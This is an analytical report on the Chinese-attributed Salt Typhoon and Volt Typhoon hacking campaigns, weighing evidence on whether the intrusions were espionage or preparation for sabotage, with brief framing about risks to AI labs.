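# Espionage and preparation for sabotage: US responses to Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, and what they imply for AI labs

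## What Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon did

Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon are two long-running hacking campaigns that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. In Salt Typhoon, hackers broke into telephone and internet companies, copied data on who called whom and where the callers were, and in some cases listened to calls. In Volt Typhoon, hackers broke into organizations that run water, power, transport and communications, copied comparatively little, and kept their access. US officials call Salt Typhoon espionage, which here means secretly obtaining information by breaking into computer networks. They call Volt Typhoon pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later.

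Espionage and preparation for sabotage look much alike at first from inside a victim's network. Both kinds of intruder need a foothold, meaning unauthorized access that they can return to, and both try to keep it hidden. A spy's goal is then to copy data out of the network, which is called exfiltration. An intruder preparing for sabotage may also copy data, such as passwords and wiring diagrams, but mainly wants to keep access until the time comes to act. Companies that build AI could face a thief who copies a model or an intruder who keeps access to the data center that runs it.

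### Names and attribution

Both names come from Microsoft, which names the hacking groups it tracks after weather. It uses "Typhoon" for groups it ties to China, and the first word distinguishes one group from another. Other security companies use their own names, so Volt Typhoon is also called Vanguard Panda, Bronze Silhouette, Voltzite and Insidious Taurus, while Salt Typhoon is also called Operator Panda, RedMike and GhostEmperor. Each name covers a cluster of intrusions that one company's analysts believe to be the work of the same people, and two companies rarely group intrusions in exactly the same way.

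*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), the main official account of Salt Typhoon, issued by the FBI with other governments, does not adopt that name. It describes activity that "partially overlaps" with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon, and uses the term "APT actors" instead. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a trade term for a capable group, usually a state's, that stays in a network for a long time.) FBI officials do use the name Salt Typhoon in interviews, so a figure from an interview and a finding from the advisory may not refer to exactly the same set of break-ins.

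Attribution, the judgment of who carried out an intrusion and for whom, is more specific for Salt Typhoon than for Volt Typhoon. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, linked the telecom intrusions to Chinese firms including Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. These firms supply cyber products and services to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and to the People's Liberation Army. In *Inside Salt Typhoon*, DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet domains, judges Sichuan Juxinhe to be a likely front for the ministry. Sichuan Juxinhe does little visible business but holds 15 software copyrights, which it may have registered for a division of the ministry.

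US agencies describe Volt Typhoon as sponsored by the Chinese state but don't say which part of the state is behind it. *Κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος about Financial Times reporting, places Volt Typhoon on the army's side of Chinese hacking, along with a group called Flax Typhoon. That army link rests on journalism, and the firms behind Salt Typhoon work for both the army and China's civilian intelligence services, so the evidence doesn't establish that civilian agencies do the spying while the army prepares for war.

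Chinese officials reject the story altogether. China Daily's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), the third in a series of Chinese reports, calls the US account of Volt Typhoon disinformation and accuses American agencies of cyberespionage.

### Salt Typhoon inside the phone companies

A phone company is a good place to spy from because it already collects much of what a spy would want to know. To connect calls and bill for them, a carrier records which number called which, when, for how long and through which cell tower. Even without hearing the calls, a spy can use the numbers to identify a target's contacts and the towers to find the target's rough location. A few months of tower records show where the target lives and works, and what their routine is.

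The calls and messages themselves cross the carrier's routers, which pass traffic between networks. According to the August 2025 advisory, excerpted in the National Law Review's *CISA Issues Advisory on Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2025), the hackers concentrated on major carriers' large backbone routers and on the routers that connect carriers to their customers' networks. Anyone who controls a router can copy what passes through it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) adds that the hackers used trusted connections between providers to move from one company's network to another's, and that they often modified routers to keep long-term access. Security specialists call such a modification an implant, which is code, hardware or a changed setting that an intruder leaves behind to keep access or to produce an effect later.

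US law also requires carriers to maintain lawful intercept systems, which copy a subscriber's calls and messages for an investigating agency when a court approves a wiretap. The hackers breached these systems, among others, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. An intruder might be able to use them to record a chosen person's conversations. The list of people under surveillance would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which might learn from it which of its own agents the Americans had found.

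According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the stolen data can let Chinese intelligence services identify and track their targets' communications and movements around the world. Besides carriers, the advisory lists government, transportation, lodging and military networks as targets, which is consistent with that use. Hotel bookings, for example, can show where a person is, as cell tower records can.

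Investigators discovered the Salt Typhoon campaign in 2024. *'Salt Typhoon' hacking campaign spreads across the globe* (Nusca, 2025) dates its start to 2019, so the hackers had about five years before anyone raised a public alarm. Early coverage focused on carriers. The US count was nine telephone and internet providers, and the press named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen among them. *Salt Typhoon Expands Its Reach* (Enterprise Security Tech, 2025), a trade publication's summary, adds Charter Communications and Windstream.

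On August 27, 2025, the day the joint advisory came out, Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, gave much larger numbers, saying that the hackers had broken into at least 200 American companies and into companies in 80 countries (Whittaker 2025, *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies*). The FBI had also notified at least 600 organizations that the group had shown interest in their systems (Defense One 2025). The hackers will have looked at some of those organizations without entering them, so the 600 is not comparable to the 200 American companies that the FBI believes they hacked.

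The carriers' accounts are milder. Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site, collected several from late 2024 and early 2025. T-Mobile reported attempted intrusions but said the hackers had not reached its systems or sensitive data. AT&T and Verizon said they had secured their networks. Lumen said an outside forensic analysis had confirmed that the hackers were gone and had found no evidence that they had accessed customer data. Outsiders cannot easily check these statements, and Leatherman still described the campaign as ongoing in August 2025.

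The FBI has disclosed little more than the order of magnitude of what the hackers took. In a post of August 28, 2025, which Mindset Online reproduces, the bureau wrote that they stole personal data belonging to millions of Americans and "in some instances surveilled communications." Hackers can copy call records in bulk, but they have to choose whose calls to listen to. According to Defense One, the operation partly targeted the phone conversations of senior American political figures, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were candidates for president and vice president when the hacking came to light.

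Salt Typhoon reportedly also broke into networks outside the phone companies. In July 2025 NBC News reported, based on a Department of Homeland Security memo, that the group had been inside one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024. The hackers collected the network's configuration and its data traffic with Guard networks in every other state. Knowing a network's configuration helps a spy read its traffic and also break into connected networks. In January 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the group had got into email systems used by staff of several House committees, including the committee on China. Both the Guard and Congress hold the kind of information that intelligence services ordinarily collect.

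### Volt Typhoon, from Guam to the water utilities

Volt Typhoon became public on May 24, 2023, more than a year before Salt Typhoon did. Microsoft (2023) reported that a Chinese state group had been active since mid-2021 in critical infrastructure organizations on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The victims were in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transportation, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education. Guam is a US island territory in the western Pacific with large American bases, and US forces would need it in a war over Taiwan. Bajak (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, led with the possibility that the hackers were laying the groundwork for cutting communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

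Microsoft was more tentative about this than the headlines suggested. It held that view with "moderate confidence," described the group as typically focused on espionage, and wrote that the hackers seemed to intend to spy and to keep their access undetected for as long as possible.

Once inside a victim's network, the hackers rarely used malware. They typed commands by hand, used administrative tools already on the victim's computers, and signed in with stolen passwords. Security specialists call this living off the land. It is hard to detect because scanners find no foreign programs and the activity looks like an administrator's normal work. The hackers also sent their traffic through hacked routers in homes and small offices, so that it looked like ordinary internet use.

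The fullest official account followed on February 7, 2024. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) is a joint advisory by CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian agency for network defense), the NSA and the FBI, with other US departments and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. It is based on the US agencies' own work at organizations that had asked for their help or learned that they had intruders. The agencies confirmed break-ins at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. Some victims were small organizations with weak security that provided a critical service to a larger organization or an important location. In some networks, the agencies saw signs that the hackers had kept access for at least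 five years. The break-ins would therefore have begun by early 2019, well before the mid-2021 date that Microsoft gave and close to the date that investigators give for Salt Typhoon.

The agencies assessed with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself on office networks to reach and disrupt operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling plant. A utility normally keeps OT separate from its office network, but the separation is often imperfect, and a few machines connect to both. The strength of the agencies' assessment of the hackers' purpose depends on evidence about their behavior and targets, which needs its own discussion.

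In one case from the advisory, the hackers signed in to a water and wastewater utility with an administrator's credentials. Over nine months, they moved from a file server to the machine that manages everyone's accounts, and eventually to a management server next to the operational technology. There they looked through saved connection profiles, which potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices. CISA and its partners do not report that the hackers touched any pump or valve. In a different break-in, the hackers reached one control system and could have moved on to a second. In some cases they could have reached a facility's surveillance cameras.

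Volt Typhoon did take data, mostly passwords. The hackers also collected diagrams and documentation on control systems, relays and switchgear from one victim's file server, and probably stole them. Elsewhere they went through directories that held construction drawings of facilities. They came back for fresh passwords, presumably because passwords expire and staff change. They probably copied one network's central account database from three servers over four years, and did very little between such visits. The advisory endorses industry reports that the hackers fall silent after stealing credentials and do not exfiltrate data, which doesn't quite fit with its own account of the stolen diagrams. Together, the passages describe hackers who took information about the victim's network and equipment and little else.

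The allied agencies expressed less concern about their own countries. The Canadian agency judged the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure to be lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but warned that an outage in the United States would probably affect Canada too. The Australian and New Zealand agencies said only that their countries could be vulnerable to similar activity.

### Silent Train

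The hacked home and office routers that Volt Typhoon used as relays in these years belonged to the KV botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller. According to Lumen's *KV-botnet*, the company's research arm, Black Lotus Labs, exposed the network in December 2023, and one part of it, used mainly to scan possible targets, then went quiet for about fifteen days. The FBI broke up the botnet that same winter, but its replacement already existed by then.

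On October 28, 2026, Lumen's Black Lotus Labs published its findings on the replacement, which it called Silent Train. Lumen is one of the carriers that Salt Typhoon entered, but it also routes a good part of the world's internet traffic, which lets it watch other hackers at work. *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*, an account of the findings on the French technology site Clubic, dates the start of Silent Train to about November 2023, nearly three years before Lumen published and a few weeks before the first disruption of the KV botnet. Use of Silent Train rose sharply after the second disruption.

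Silent Train differs from its predecessor mainly in having no fixed membership. For each session, the hackers linked several hijacked devices into a chain from a rented server outside the United States to a device inside the country, close to the victim, so that the traffic looked domestic. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, said the hackers could put together a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). Afterwards they cleaned the devices and abandoned the chain. Lumen counted more than 27 classes of device, each with its usual place in the chain. From early 2025, according to Clubic, some business equipment stayed in use for one to three months instead of a single session.

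The hackers did their scouting through other channels and kept Silent Train for more sensitive work. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* lists its uses as breaking in, obtaining passwords, exfiltrating data and returning to earlier victims. Much of this work targeted management systems, the software administrators use to run a whole fleet of computers or network devices. An intruder who controls one such system doesn't have to move slowly from server to server, as the hackers had at the water utility. Lumen tied the network to four campaigns, and probably a fifth, that exploited flaws in such products that their makers didn't know about at the time.

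Lumen's Black Lotus Labs had detected one of these campaigns in the summer of 2024, when it found a hidden backdoor in a network management product at four American victims and one foreign one, all internet providers or companies that manage other firms' systems (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024). At that point the lab had only "medium" confidence that Volt Typhoon was responsible. According to the 2026 findings, the campaign was one of those that ran over Silent Train.

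Some evidence also suggests that the hackers have changed their habits. In a separate report, researchers at Cisco, the network equipment maker, described a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train's. That group planted custom malware in systems that control corporate networks and took the keys that protect those networks' traffic. The overlap doesn't prove that the same people are behind both. If they are, Volt Typhoon is no longer living off the land as strictly as it did in 2023, and it is collecting material that could be used to read communications as well as disrupt them.

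Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims since it first saw the activity. They include telecom providers, government bodies, defense contractors, satellite communications firms, universities with military ties, and organizations in water, energy, transport, aviation and the emergency services. A typical session targeted one to five victims, often just one. The hackers focused most on Hawaii, California and Texas, which all host bases, contractors and logistics networks that support US operations in the Indo-Pacific. Lumen's researchers consider this pattern consistent with pre-positioning. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that US officials allow for both espionage and pre-positioning, because such targets suit intelligence gathering and an adversary could also use them to shut off power or slow a military response.

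DiMolfetta's *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026) cites sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities have also been affected. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which summarizes his article, adds that there were two sources, who spoke anonymously, and that the period was roughly the past year. The number of sites and what happened at them are not public, so there is less evidence for this than for any other part of the record.

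Horka told Kapko that his team's observations "should not be interpreted as a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity." That caution is justified because Lumen sees the traffic that crosses its own network and recognizes the chains whose pattern it has learned, so it would not have counted a session that met neither condition. "Hundreds" is best read as a minimum. It is also unclear whether the activity has ended. Horka thinks there is no single network to take down and that the hackers can replace whatever defenders remove, although Clubic describes the network as neutralized. In April 2026, the agencies of ten countries warned that Chinese groups now use such relay networks routinely and at scale, with tens of thousands of hijacked household and office devices to draw on, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported.

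### The two campaigns compared

| | Salt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | Nine US telephone and internet providers at first count, later at least 200 US companies and victims in 80 countries (Whittaker); also government, transport, lodging and military networks (National Law Review) | Communications, energy, transport and water organizations, including on Guam (CISA); later also defense contractors, government bodies and universities, with a focus on Hawaii, California and Texas (Help Net Security) |
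| **Data taken** | Personal data of millions of Americans, and some people's communications (FBI post, in Mindset Online) | Mainly passwords and account databases, plus diagrams and documents on control equipment (CISA) |
| **Known effects** | Surveillance, with senior political figures among the targets (Defense One); no publicly reported disruption of phone service | No publicly reported outage; potential access to controls for water treatment, wells and a substation at one utility (CISA) |
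| **Duration** | From 2019 (Nusca); the FBI called it ongoing in August 2025 (Enterprise Security Tech) | Some footholds at least five years old by February 2024 (CISA); Silent Train in use from late 2023 (Kapko) |

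## How an intrusion comes to be read as preparation for sabotage

No public report describes Volt Typhoon turning off a pump or a breaker. The US claim that the hackers were preparing to do so is a judgment about their purpose, inferred from where they went, what they took and what they left alone.

### Two purposes, one foothold

Espionage succeeds when a copy of the information reaches whoever wanted it, whereas pre-positioning succeeds if the access still works when someone decides to use it to disrupt the system. Sabotage is the disruption itself. An intruder can pre-position for years and then lose access without ever sabotaging anything.

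Military planners use the term "operational preparation of the environment" for peacetime work that makes a later operation possible. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), an article on how hacking could worsen a crisis between the United States and China, quotes the Pentagon's 2010 definition of the cyber version. The definition covers identifying data, network configurations or physical structures in order to find a system's vulnerabilities, and securing future access to a system, or control over it, "during anticipated hostilities." Spies do nearly the same things. They map networks to find the files they want, and they secure future access so that they can keep collecting. The Pentagon's definition excludes intelligence work by covering only "non-intelligence enabling functions," so it separates the two by purpose and doesn't give defenders an observable sign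 that would tell them apart.

Attackers need this preparation because a serious cyberattack has to fit its target. The same missile can hit many places, but code that wrecks the equipment in one plant usually does nothing in another. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months or years of reconnaissance inside Iranian networks, and its makers could not have used it against North Korea's centrifuges. A review of the 2015 cyberattack that blacked out part of Ukraine attributed its success more to the attackers' long reconnaissance than to their tools or expertise. Attacks that flood a website with traffic from outside need no foothold, but they do less damage, as Iran's 2012 attacks on American banks showed.

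Spies and saboteurs do much the same work until the last step. They get into a network, obtain an administrator's privileges, learn the layout and hide. From there, they can copy or delete a file with a single command. Chinese military scholars wrote in the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* that an operator can turn cyber surveillance into an attack by pressing a key. Buchanan and Cunningham also cite some evidence that the Ukrainian blackout began as an espionage operation and became an attack only later. If so, a correct early assessment of that intrusion as espionage would have become badly wrong within a few months.

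The keystroke image is an exaggeration. Deleting files takes one command, but opening the right breakers in the right order takes knowledge of that particular grid. According to another Chinese military text, preparing an attack requires deeper reconnaissance and much greater concealment than ordinary spying. An intruder who has done only the reconnaissance needed for spying could therefore cause a crude outage at short notice but would need more time to cause a lasting one.

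### Buchanan's dilemma and the replies to it

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) bases a theory of international conflict on this overlap. It starts from the security dilemma, an idea John Herz and Robert Jervis developed in the decades before the internet. When one state arms to protect itself, its rivals feel less safe and arm in turn, so states that don't want war can still move closer to it.

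In Buchanan's version, a state that wants the option of a cyberattack has to enter the other side's networks well in advance. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to enter them, because the best place to learn what foreign hackers are planning is inside those hackers' own systems. A state that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or only defending itself, so it has reason to fear an attack and launch more intrusions of its own.

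The defensive motive does little to explain Volt Typhoon, since a water utility runs no hacking operations for China to watch, but the third step does apply. Buchanan and Cunningham list clues to an intruder's purpose that a defender might use. An intrusion that starts just before a crisis may be meant to influence the crisis. An intruder who is easy to find may have skipped stealth because an attack was due soon. Small test attacks could also point to an attack, as could a burst of communication with an implant, though routine spying can produce such a burst too, and an attack can come without one. Industrial control systems are more likely to be targets for preparation than for intelligence gathering, though Buchanan and Cunningham allow for exceptions here too.

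The intruder cannot easily reassure the victim that it is only spying. Admitting to a foothold would help the victim remove it. The victim would also have little reason to trust a promise to use the foothold only for spying, because the intruder could change its mind without the victim seeing any difference.

American officials have previously read intrusions as more threatening than they were. In 1998, while tension with Iraq was high, hackers got into US military logistics and communications networks, and the general responsible for information operations worried that they could delay a deployment. Investigators eventually traced the break-in, which the government had named Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Soon afterwards, in a case named Moonlight Maze, Russian hackers copied material from unclassified American networks on a large scale. This was espionage,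 but John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war."

*Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) contains three scholars' reviews of Buchanan's book and his reply. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, accepted that spying and preparing an attack look alike but doubted that the resemblance leads to war. He pointed to war games in which American officials and officers held back from cyberattacks early on because they seemed too provocative, and later because they seemed less effective than ordinary weapons. States that had suffered real hacking had mostly done nothing or imposed sanctions. He also argued that hackers who try to break something put their access at risk, because they reveal the methods that got them in and can no longer use them to spy. Hackers whose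 access is good for collecting secrets therefore have a continuing reason to keep spying rather than attack.

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell questioned the evidence because intelligence agencies that warn about foreign hackers are often also asking for money and authority, and security companies that publish reports on hackers sell protection from them. Her concern applies to Volt Typhoon because nearly everything the public knows about it comes from such agencies and companies. Buchanan answered that competing companies often reach the same findings, and that some researchers in the field have nothing to sell. His answer works better for technical findings than for judgments of purpose. Two companies can independently confirm that a hacker used a stolen password, but if both infer preparation for war from the same list of victims, the second inference adds little to the first.

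Nina Kollars of Franklin & Marshall College asked who the intruder is. Skilled hackers move between government work, private jobs and mischief, so a victim may be unsure whether a state ordered the intrusion or merely benefited from it. Buchanan agreed that this deserved study but thought states could do things that individuals could not.

Buchanan conceded that no state had ever answered a cyberattack with a military strike. He worried about a crisis, when leaders have little time and already suspect the other side. He and his critics agree that the evidence rarely settles what an intrusion is for, but none of them claim it is worthless. It could still make one purpose much more likely than the other.

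### The case for reading Volt Typhoon as preparation

American confidence in this reading grew in stages. Microsoft held it with "moderate confidence" in May 2023, which *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, reports as "medium confidence." The day Microsoft published its assessment, Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, introduced the government's first advisory on the group by citing China's years of stealing intellectual property and sensitive data, MeriTalk reported. A day later Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director, told CNN that he agreed with Microsoft. By February 2024 the agencies had high confidence in the reading, though they tied any attack to "a major crisis or conflict," in CISA's words, without predicting that an attack would come.

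The first clue is that a spy could learn little from some of the victims. In Breaking Defense's *Chinese ‘Volt Typhoon’ hack underlines shift in Beijing’s targets, skills*, Joyce said that some of the activity "yields no intelligence value." A foreign intelligence service could learn whom a senator calls by hacking a phone company, but from a small water utility it would get only information such as water pressure and overdue bills. Spying is therefore a poor explanation when a capable state group spends years in such a utility's network.

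The best-known example is an intrusion at the public utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, Massachusetts, reported by Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* says the hackers spent 300 days "in the US electric grid" in 2023, which makes one local utility sound like the national system. A blackout in Littleton would not delay a fleet on its way to Taiwan, so the intrusion looks like preparation for sabotage only if the hackers were collecting many such footholds or learning how American utilities work. They may instead have found the utility by scanning the internet for weak devices, since small utilities tend to have weak security. They might then have kept the access in case it proved useful, without any plan for Littleton.

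Movement toward operational technology is better evidence of preparation for sabotage, because it is less likely to happen by chance. At the water utility in CISA's advisory, the hackers had already reached the password database and the file server, which would have satisfied most spies, but they kept going until they could look through saved connections to the control systems. However, they apparently only looked, and someone stealing industrial know-how might have taken the same path.

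The Volt Typhoon hackers also stayed for a long time and did very little. Joyce described the goal as "a quiet, long-lasting intrusion." A long stay isn't enough to show preparation for sabotage, since Salt Typhoon stayed for years as well. But Salt Typhoon kept copying call records and communications, whereas Volt Typhoon mostly came back to refresh its passwords. That fits sabotage better than spying, because a saboteur only needs to check that the access still works, and a spy gains nothing from it without collecting information. A spy might keep access in reserve in case the victim became interesting, but it is hard to see why a water utility would interest a spy.

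The targets' location also suggests preparation for sabotage, but less strongly. Guam and some of the hackers' other targets would matter to US forces in a war over Taiwan. But a spy would also go to a military hub to count ships and track supplies. From location alone, an analyst can infer that the hackers care about a Pacific war, but not whether they mean to watch the American response or slow it down. Location is more informative when combined with the first clue, as when the victim near the base is a water company rather than a defense contractor.

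Specialists who accepted this reading still disagreed about how alarming it was. John Hultquist, chief analyst at the security company Mandiant, saw very good reason to believe that the hackers were securing access for possible disruption. But he added that such probing happens fairly regularly and that preparing for an attack is different from planning one. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the story overhyped and called it "cybersecurity as performance art." He did not dispute that China was in the networks, but he thought the government had known for some time and that nothing about the intrusion suggested an imminent attack.

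Bamber and Shelley's case page describes Volt Typhoon as a long-running espionage campaign that analysts assessed to be pre-positioning, and they classify it under data theft and "hijacking with misuse." An incident database has to record what the hackers demonstrably did, which was to break in, take some data and stay. The word "pre-positioning" adds a conclusion about what they would have done next.

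### What was said in Geneva

The only evidence of purpose from the Chinese side comes from a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 between Chinese officials and members of the outgoing Biden administration. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in April 2025 that the Chinese delegation had linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities, airports and other targets to growing US support for Taiwan.

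The report was more careful than the headlines, which called this an admission. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the central passage, in which a former US official familiar with the meeting described the Chinese official's remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous." Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. No transcript is public, so readers have only a newspaper's report of how a former official described the remarks and the delegation's interpretation of them.

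SecurityWeek adds that the discussion focused on Volt Typhoon, though Salt Typhoon also came up. It also reports that American officials concluded afterwards that the intrusions were meant to scare the United States out of a war over Taiwan. The hint surprised the officials. Until then, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, Chinese officials had blamed the campaign on criminals or accused the Americans of having an overactive imagination. Beijing returned to denial once the story was out. The Chinese foreign ministry rejected the report as a "distortion of facts," according to a Global Times headline that a reader posted under Schneier's article.

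The remarks, if the Americans understood them correctly, support the US reading because they connect China's government to the intrusions and the intrusions to a war over Taiwan. The connection to Taiwan is hard to reconcile with ordinary spying, since a government doesn't usually warn a rival by revealing that it spies on it.

Caution is warranted, though, because a government that wants to frighten a rival gains from letting the rival believe it has a dangerous capability, whether or not it does. By December 2024 the United States had been describing Volt Typhoon as a wartime threat for more than a year, so a Chinese diplomat could exploit that fear without giving anything up, perhaps without knowing what the hackers could do. Chinese military writing does treat such access as a means of deterrence. Buchanan and Cunningham cite a 2016 article by an unnamed expert at the army's Academy of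 Military Science, who argued that deterrence in cyberspace requires peacetime reconnaissance and hidden ways back into the adversary's networks. An intruder who aims to deter is still pre-positioning, because the threat works only if the disruption is possible.

The denials are less informative than the hint. China would deny either a spying or a sabotage operation, so a denial hardly helps to distinguish the two.

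### Putting the clues into odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine clues like these. An analyst starts with prior odds, the odds of preparation against spying before looking at the particular intrusion. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable that evidence would be if the hackers were preparing sabotage, divided by how probable it would be if they were spying. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

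new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the two cases only loosely resemble the two campaigns.

Suppose that for every four intrusions by capable states into infrastructure companies that are spying, one is preparation for sabotage. The prior odds of preparation are then 1:4, a 20 percent chance. Now suppose the victim is a utility with few secrets, which is three times as likely if the intrusion is preparation, and the hackers moved toward the control systems, which is four times as likely. Long access is about equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds. Together, the evidence is 3 × 4 = 12 times as likely if the intrusion is preparation, so the new odds are 12:4, or 3:1, and the probability of preparation is 75 percent.

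In a second intrusion, hackers break into a phone company. They control routers they could use to cut service, which is 2.5 times as likely if they are preparing for sabotage as if they are only spying. They also copy call records in bulk, which is only a quarter as likely if they are preparing for sabotage. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.625, so the new odds of preparation are 0.625:4. The bulk copying outweighs the ability to cut service, and the probability of preparation falls to about 14 percent.

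The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Prior odds, preparation to spying | Prior probability | After evidence 12 times as likely under preparation | After evidence 0.625 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:19 | 5% | 39% | 3% |
| 1:9 | 10% | 57% | 6% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 75% | 14% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 92% | 38% |

Two analysts who agree on every technical detail of the utility case can thus reach estimates of 39 and 92 percent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, how policymakers read an intrusion is likely to depend on how much they trust the intruding country, how critical the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. Their trust in the country affects the prior they start from.

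China's past conduct is one reason for a low prior on sabotage. In *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in 2025 that China "has no history of disruptive cyber attacks that stop networks from working." He finds Volt Typhoon alarming partly because it breaks with that record. The record has at least one exception. In his reply to the reviewers convened by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan mentions that in 2015 China turned its internet censorship system into a weapon against GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That attack needed no foothold inside GitHub's network, so it is poor evidence about hidden access in utilities.

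The absence of past sabotage is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if China were preparing to disrupt American infrastructure only in a war, it would not have done so yet. Chinese military doctrine raises the prior probability that an intrusion is preparation for sabotage. Buchanan and Cunningham quote a 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science that describes infiltrating and paralyzing an adversary's important civilian networks as part of a campaign. This justifies only a moderate increase, because doctrine shows what an army wants to be able to do, and every army wants to be able to do more than it actually does.

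Multiplying the factors can also mislead, because it assumes that the clues are independent, which they seldom are. A hacker who breaks into a water utility is likely to come across its control systems whatever the motive, because running them is most of what a utility's computers do. If the move toward control systems adds a factor of only 1.5 once the choice of victim is known, the evidence is 4.5 times as likely under preparation, and the probability of preparation drops from 75 to 53 percent. When a report lists five indicators, readers may count them as five separate reasons, though they may amount to two or three.

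Weighing the odds that an intrusion is preparation for sabotage against the odds that it is spying also treats the two as mutually exclusive, although one group can do both. A network's owner may find it more practical to ask what the intruder could do with the access and how soon.

### Three cases that do not sort neatly

Salt Typhoon is the standard example of espionage, but the hackers also had access that could be used to cut service. MeriTalk's *CISA: China-Backed Hackers Targeting Global Infrastructure* describes how they rewrote the lists that control who may connect to a router, changed its management settings and ran hidden software containers on it. Someone who can rewrite a router's settings can usually also make it stop passing traffic. Buchanan wrote that America's access to foreign telecom networks likewise helps it both gather secrets and deliver malicious code.

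The type of victim doesn't settle the matter either, because Volt Typhoon also entered communications companies, and Microsoft's first warning was about the loss of communications between the United States and Asia. Espionage is the better reading of Salt Typhoon because the hackers used their access for years to collect the kind of information that passes through phone companies, some of it from senior politicians. But that is a judgment about their motive, and it doesn't assure a carrier that the same people, or colleagues who take over the access, would leave the routers running in a war.

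Volt Typhoon probably stole diagrams of plant equipment from a utility. Judged by conduct, this is espionage, because the hackers secretly copied information out of a network. It also fits the Pentagon's definition of preparation almost word for word, because they were identifying physical structures. It is unclear whether they did so to find vulnerabilities, which the definition also requires.

Stolen documents that are specific to one site can point toward sabotage, but only where they have no comparable use for spying. A manufacturer's general design for a transformer is useful to a competitor who wants to build one, whereas a drawing of how the breakers in a particular substation are connected is useful mainly to an engineer who works there, someone who wants to shut it down, or perhaps a military planner choosing targets for missiles. The information that makes a precise attack possible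 is usually specific to the site, as Stuxnet showed. But the Army National Guard network configuration that Salt Typhoon reportedly took is just as specific, and it has an obvious use for a spy.

On October 8, 2026, ten agencies from seven countries published an advisory about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company with government contracts. The same day, the FBI seized seven web domains that supported two of the company's hacking tools. The company supports hackers whose methods match those of Flax Typhoon, another group in Microsoft's naming scheme.

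The behavior the agencies describe is overwhelmingly theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China’s Integrity Technology Group* quotes them as writing that the company's services contribute to a wider Chinese hacking industry that "aims to exfiltrate sensitive data from victims around the world." The hackers guessed passwords for email accounts and copied mailboxes in bulk. iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools* reports that they also ran a web application that let third parties read the stolen mail. The FBI recovered an archive of messages from government bodies, police forces, health systems and religious institutions in Southeast Asia.

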